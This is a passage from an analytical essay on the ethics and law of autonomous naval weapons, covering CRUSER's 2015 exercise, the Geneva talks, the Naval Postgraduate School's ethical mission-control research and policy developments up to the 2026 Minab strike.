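A navy shouldn't be able to escape a duty by calling its submarine a torpedo. The important difference between the two cases is how long ago a person last judged the target, since far more can change in three days than in eight minutes. Sparrow and Lucas came close to this point when they granted that a delay of days might shake our confidence even in something we regard as a weapon. Limiting how long the submarine may hunt without fresh orders would address the problem more directly than a label would, though each contact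 with its base would reduce its secrecy somewhat.

If the submarine sinks a frigate that is still fighting, there will be sailors in the water. Nobody expects a cruise missile to rescue survivors, and Sparrow and Lucas would excuse a long-range torpedo too. But a large robot submarine is more like a ship, and designers could equip it to release life rafts or emergency beacons. Its duty to help might be stricter than a crewed ship's, since a rescue would not endanger a crew. However, the duty applies only to those able to help, so a navy could avoid it by leaving out the rafts. Sparrow and Lucas therefore wanted people to think the question through before navies designed many more of these craft.

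### The April 2015 exercise

The next month, CRUSER asked junior officers to set questions like these aside and imagine future forces. "Exploring the Operational Limits of Military Robots" ran from 14 to 16 April 2015. One team worked on the Monterey campus and two at SSC Pacific, a Navy laboratory in San Diego. In its news story on the first day, the Naval Postgraduate School (2015) said the junior officers came from the Third Fleet, headquartered in San Diego.

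Englehorn described the method as "taking the lawyers and ethicists out of the mix". The teams were to describe their vision of the future battlefield "without the constraints of policy, law and ethics". CRUSER reasoned that ethical problems arise because forces want robots to meet an operational need. If officers first said what they needed, later discussions could work out which policies and laws would "enable the warfighters" and which ethical issues to settle in the process.

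This is a reasonable way to start. Junior officers may hold back an idea if they expect a lawyer in the room to object, and people who write rules without knowing what forces want may prohibit something harmless or overlook something dangerous. The officers had presumably had some training in the law of armed conflict and would have remembered it during the three days. Directive 3000.09 also required a legal review before a weapon entered formal development, so a bad idea from the exercise could not have gone straight into production.

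The main objection is that if officers settle on a concept first, it will already have supporters by the time lawyers and ethicists can object. Englehorn adds to this worry by describing law mainly as a way to enable what officers want to do. Some ethical requirements also affect the design. A team that plans a submarine with no room for life rafts has already made a choice about survivors, perhaps without noticing. CRUSER could have answered much of this objection by having a lawyer and an ethicist question the teams about their plans on the last day.

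The practical effect of the omission is hard to judge, because Englehorn's summary describes none of the teams' ideas and CRUSER offered its full report only on request. However, Stewart (2015), in *Students, Faculty Explore Ethics of Unmanned Combat Systems*, reported that CRUSER's director, Ray Buettner, led a seminar in Monterey on the first day, with the Naval Academy joining by video. The seminar dealt with the ethical questions that the exercise left out.

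### Buettner's case and the Geneva meeting

In the same week, from 13 to 17 April, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. The school's story called the timing a coincidence. The Geneva meeting was an informal meeting of experts that could not adopt rules, and the talks continued in later years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that included Human Rights Watch, attended to press for a ban on autonomous weapons before any country fielded them.

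Buettner asked the seminar whether machines should ever be able to decide to kill and, if so, what "decide" would mean. CAPTOR "decides" to launch when a sound matches a stored pattern. A submarine that patrols for three days and picks one ship out of several makes a more complicated choice, though it may also be following its programmers' rules. A ban on machines that "decide" to kill could therefore cover CAPTOR, or it could cover nothing if deciding requires a mind.

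Buettner thought it more useful to ask where the human stands "relative to the selection of the target and the decision to engage". Supporters of a ban had come to much the same question, but their answer differed from the Pentagon's. Many of them argued in Geneva for *meaningful human control*, by which they meant that a person should control each individual attack. The Pentagon's policy allowed a commander to exercise judgement earlier, when sending the weapon out. The example of the surrendered frigate supports the campaigners, because the judgement made on Monday was out of date by Thursday. The example of the ship's gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile supports the Pentagon, because the ship might be lost if a person had to approve every shot.

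Buettner also pointed to the debate, which Foust had joined in 2013, over whether people or machines are more likely to make fatal errors. If machines make fewer errors, people could die because of a ban. Some opponents denied that machines could be made safe enough. Fleischman concluded in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* that no software "ethical controller" could contain the dangers, a prediction that better technology could prove wrong. Many campaigners also held that a human being should make the decision to kill another, even if a machine would choose targets more accurately.

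The school's story raised the question of who is to blame when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, but quoted no answer from Buettner. Days before the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch had published a report arguing that commanders and manufacturers would usually escape liability, and it cited this responsibility gap as a reason for a treaty.

Buettner thought a ban was unnecessary because existing law already provided adequate safeguards. The British government took a similar position that week. Their argument had some merit, since the law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, and a commander already breaks it by sending a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded city. But existing law had no rule on how much human control an attack requires.

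According to the school, Buettner was also relying partly on Directive 3000.09. But the directive was American policy, which the Defense Department could change and no other country had to follow. It might reassure people about the US Navy, but the Navy could not use it to predict what an opponent would build. The campaigners wanted a treaty partly for that reason.

Buettner added that no country had declared an intention to deploy "a totally autonomous lethal system that decides who to kill and when", and that almost all fully autonomous systems were defensive. The first point suggests that there was no emergency, but it is also why campaigners wanted to act then, before governments had spent money on the weapons and built plans around them. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the same technology can often be used to attack. Sparrow and Lucas described software that lets one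 person supervise several robot boats as they swarm to intercept enemy vessels, and noted that such boats could also swarm to overwhelm an enemy ship's defences.

Buettner's last argument came from Wayne Hughes, a retired Navy captain who taught at the school and had written a well-known book on fleet tactics. Hughes held that the "fundamental error" in debates about military robots was "to think that we have choice". The technology was coming quickly, opponents would exploit it, and a navy that did not prepare would be taken by surprise. (The school's story runs Hughes's words into Buettner's, so parts of this may be Buettner's own.)

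The history of the submarine supports Hughes. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting its crew to safety. The rule failed in the Second World War. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. Submarines were too useful, and they could not follow the rule without giving up the secrecy that protected them. Robot submarines have the same need for secrecy, which makes a requirement for constant human control especially hard to enforce under water.

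Campaigners for a ban had a good counterexample from the same convention. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely in battle. So governments can sometimes choose to forgo a weapon even when the technology is available. Blinding lasers were much less valuable than submarines, however, and armies had other ways to achieve the same ends. Navies would find some autonomous weapons very hard to give up, such as a submarine that can operate without radio contact. They might miss others less, such as a machine that hunts individual people. A ban on only the second kind would be more likely to last than a ban on both.

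Verification is a more serious problem for the campaigners. A remotely operated boat and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an inspector could not easily tell whether a navy was obeying a ban. Each side might then build the weapons out of fear that the other was doing so in secret. Hughes's argument can add to that fear, because a navy that assumes its rivals will build the weapons has a reason to build them first.

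Even if Hughes was right about opponents, that is only a reason for a navy to prepare. It could study autonomous weapons and practise defending against them while still declining to field some kinds itself, just as armies that have given up chemical weapons still train with gas masks.

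## CRUSER's ethics work after April 2015 and the rules on autonomous weapons since

The April 2015 exercise appears to have been the last event in the Robo-Ethics series. In September 2016, the list of past events on CRUSER's website had four Robo-Ethics entries, none later than April 2015 (CRUSER, 2016). CRUSER was still funding research on the ethics of unmanned systems in 2021, and Brutzman and Blais (2021) set out the aims of one such project in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. It is unclear whether CRUSER was still operating in 2026.

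### A conference and a workshop

In October 2015 CRUSER supported an academic conference in Monterey, "The Future of Just War". Just war theory is the branch of philosophy concerned with when a war is justified and how people may fight it. Shortly before the conference opened, Englehorn reported that reviewers had chosen 37 papers from over 90 submissions. Ethicists, whom CRUSER had left out of the April exercise, supplied much of the programme. The main speakers included Jeff McMahan of Oxford and Helen Frowe of Stockholm, both philosophers of war. Several sessions dealt with cyber war and robotic weapons.

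Heather Roff, who had opposed autonomous weapons in the 2013 debate, was due to speak on "command responsibility" for them. Under that legal doctrine, a commander can be guilty of war crimes committed by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and did not prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. A court could still convict a commander for his own recklessness, but prosecutors would have to prove that his decision to send the weapon was reckless, not just that he failed to supervise it.

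CRUSER returned to scenarios at a workshop from 19 to 22 September 2016, where small teams of junior officers and young engineers planned for an imaginary war in a coastal city in 2030. According to Ehrlich (2016), in *CRUSER Hosts Annual Warfare Innovation Continuum Workshop*, their challenge was to use autonomous systems both ethically and effectively. Jeffrey Kline, CRUSER's former director, told them that this kind of warfare makes the heaviest demands on command and communication. A robot is also likely to meet the most civilians in such warfare, so it may have the most trouble getting human help where it most needs it.

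The workshop's timetable listed talks on minesweeping, communications networks and cyber security, but none with ethics or law in its title. The speakers or teams may have raised ethical problems anyway, and Buettner did ask whether Google's self-driving cars count as autonomous when they have no understanding of good or evil. He expected military robots to develop as the cars had, by sharing information across a network, rather than as individual weapons. That would make accountability harder, because if one drone spots a truck, a second classifies it and a third fires, investigators have to trace a mistake through three machines and perhaps three units.

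### Writing limits into a robot's orders

Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School took a more technical approach. They wanted to write ethical limits into a robot's orders in a form that both the robot and its commander could follow. CRUSER had funded some of this work as early as fiscal 2012, and George Lucas co-wrote one of the group's papers in 2013. Their approach has much in common with the tightly scripted missions that Lucas recommended.

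Brutzman compared robots to sailors, who have to qualify for a job before they do it at sea. He told a CRUSER meeting in July 2016 that robots unable to follow orders, or to stop at the limits of those orders, "have no right being out there" (Ehrlich, 2016, *CRUSER Hosts TechCon 2016*).

The method grew out of experience with two robot submarines. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the missile maker Raytheon, Wu's employer, describes both. The first, Phoenix, went to sea in the 1990s with software that reasoned from general rules to its next action. It worked well, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove that such reasoning would carry out a mission correctly. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed diagram of steps, so the researchers could test every possible outcome. Neither submarine had ethical limits in its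 software. The group began to add them in the early 2010s, with larger and more powerful robots in mind.

A mission in this system is a set of goals, each of which can end in *success*, *failure* or an *exception*. An exception means the robot has broken one of its limits or is about to. The orders specify the next goal for each ending, so the robot never has to invent a plan.

In one of the group's simpler examples, a robot submarine searches an area, collects a sample there, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and goes home. If the first search fails, it skips the sample and moves on to the second area. If continuing would break a limit, such as staying 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, it gives up both searches and goes to the meeting point.

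Because no goal in this mission repeats, the number of ways it can go is limited. Five goals with three possible endings each give at most 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and a computer, or an officer with enough time, can check them all. Twenty goals would give up to about 3.5 billion. The group therefore wanted to keep the top level of a mission short and leave details such as steering to lower levels of software.

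Some limits apply to the whole mission and others to a single goal. Each must be a yes-or-no test that the robot can answer itself or ask a person to answer. A robot with the right sensors can test "Stay 1,000 metres from other vessels", but "Do not cause excessive civilian harm" is not a test of this kind, so whoever writes or approves the orders still has to judge proportionality.

Before launch, software checks the orders against an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of the things a mission can contain and how they may relate. For example, a mission must have exactly one starting goal, and the vehicle must be able to carry out every goal and detect every breach of a limit. If a submarine is ordered to avoid surface ships but cannot detect them, the software should reject the mission. In 2017 the researchers were still looking for a good way to express some of the rules containing "every"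 in their chosen language.

According to the Naval Postgraduate School's project web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the check should confirm that orders are precise, unambiguous and free of contradictions. This is useful, but a clear order can still be immoral. An order to shell a hospital could pass if nobody had set a limit forbidding it, and the robot would then carry out an order that a sailor might refuse.

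### A mission against pirates

Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, drew up orders for an armed robot that goes to help a merchant ship under attack from pirates in small boats. Its commander is on a warship too far away to step in. The main steps are these:

1. *Approach.* The robot travels to the merchant ship's estimated position, finds the ship and follows it, staying out of range of small arms. It sends regular reports. If it needs guidance and cannot reach its commander, it heads for a recovery point.
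2. *Identification.* The robot confirms what its commander has authorised. It photographs the vessels nearby and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A person must confirm the classifications before the robot may use lethal force.
3. *Warning.* If the commander agrees, the robot warns the pirates by loudspeaker, light, siren and radio, and watches how they respond. The commander can order further warnings or a warning shot.
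4. *Attack.* If the pirates attack and the commander has authorised lethal force, the robot fires on their boats, starting with the greatest threat to the merchant ship. It keeps checking for new orders, and the commander can call off the attack.

If the pirates retreat, the robot goes back to following the merchant ship. If the robot runs low on ammunition, someone must decide whether it should hold some in reserve or fight to the finish.

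The strength of this plan is that an investigator could find out who confirmed that a boat was hostile and who authorised the attack. But the robot may have to warn, watch and fire repeatedly, so there is no longer a short list of possible missions to check. Brutzman and colleagues accepted that some repetition was necessary and relied on time limits, fuel limits and human checkpoints to end it.

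The human checkpoints can also be weaker than they look. In the pirate mission, the commander must order lethal force before the robot uses it, but Brutzman and colleagues' general scheme also lets supervisors authorise critical steps in advance, with the permission stored in the robot's memory. Stored permission can go out of date, as with the frigate that surrendered.

### When the robot is wrong about what it sees

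In April 2016, McGhee said, "Ethical constraints on robot mission execution are possible today." He saw no need to wait for advances in artificial intelligence, and thought it a moral imperative to put such constraints immediately into every robot that could harm people or property. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2017) reproduces his statement.

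McGhee was right about limits that depend on position, depth, time or a commander's message, since robots could already measure or receive these. A limit such as "fire only on pirates" is different, because the robot must first recognise a pirate. The group distrusted artificial intelligence at the top level of a mission, where its behaviour would be hard to predict, but was willing to use it for individual tasks. It argued that if a task failed, the orders would already name the next step. However, a robot that mistakes fishermen for pirates does not detect the error, so it reports success and moves on to the next goal.

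Even a fairly accurate robot could make this mistake often. Suppose it passes 200 small boats in a month, four of them crewed by pirates. If it recognises all four but also mislabels 2% of the other 196, it will report about eight pirate boats, roughly half of them innocent. The orders could be flawless, and the check before launch would find nothing wrong.

Brutzman and colleagues built a mission around the problem. In their hardest scenario, an enemy secretly attaches devices to a hospital ship in harbour that make it emit the electronic signals of a threatening warship. In one version, a swarm of defensive robots detects the signals and attacks at once, and may sink the hospital ship. In the other, the robots try to identify the source and ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the defenders search for the intruders instead.

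Brutzman and colleagues called the first outcome a war crime. That is probably too simple, because an honest mistake about a target is not usually a crime, though a commander who switches on weapons that make no attempt to identify their targets may well be reckless. In Brutzman and McGhee's diagrams, both versions attach the condition "lethal force authorized" to the attack. In the first version, this did not save the hospital ship because general permission to defend the harbour was enough to meet the condition. In the second, the ship was saved because someone who could identify it was asked about that particular target.

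That remedy works only if the person has information the robots lack. An officer in the harbour can see a white ship with red crosses, but one 500 kilometres away, with only the robots' report, might approve the attack.

The group's other remedy was to require robots to pass tests before being given a task. Brutzman and colleagues proposed four levels, from rescuing a sailor close to the ship to using lethal force against an enemy who practises deception. These tests could at least measure how often a robot misidentifies boats, which checking its orders cannot do, but an enemy can invent a trick that the tests did not include.

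The evidence came mainly from simulations. In their undated project summary *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais described progress on simulated test missions and said they were working towards field experiments. Simulations can show that a robot follows its orders when told that a boat is hostile, but they are much weaker evidence that it will recognise a hostile boat in bad light and heavy seas.

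The researchers also thought their method would keep people responsible, because a commander who understands every branch of a mission can fairly answer for it. They held that such a commander is liable even for results nobody foresaw. Yet they also held that a commander must be able to foresee an outcome to be liable for it, and a commander may be unable to foresee a misidentification in any particular case. Their method therefore reduces the responsibility gap but does not eliminate it.

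### Policy up to December 2026

Buettner had argued in 2015 that existing rules were enough, partly because of Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 revision kept the directive's main rule but added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. It also removed the need for senior review of supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft against objects such as missiles and drones. The ship's gun that previously needed this review on a boat with no crew could now be exempt.

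The definitions remained contentious. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July 2026 that they needed an update. Meanwhile Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, described as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service would set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the project, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.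 A new command gives autonomous weapons a powerful sponsor inside the department, but it does not in itself change how much human judgement an attack requires.

The Geneva talks moved more slowly. Governments set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the governments endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The experts were due to report to a review conference in November 2026 on what an agreement might contain.

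Supporters of new rules also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions do not bind governments. The Assembly voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 to address the risks of autonomous weapons, and 166 to 3 a year later to hold further consultations. In November 2025, the committee that prepares its disarmament resolutions backed another by 156 to 5. The United States and Russia, two of the countries most able to build these weapons, opposed it.

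### The strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the question of accountability. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven, a Palantir targeting system that includes artificial intelligence, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Maven's part in the Minab strike is disputed. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on artificial intelligence. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

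If a person did approve the target, the weapon was not autonomous under the directive, and there is someone to question. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and when a system produces targets that quickly, there may be little time to check them. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many officers presumably shared the work and some targets may have been chosen long before. If the intelligence wrongly listed the school as a military site, an officer who consulted only the same records would have been no more likely than the software to notice the mistake.
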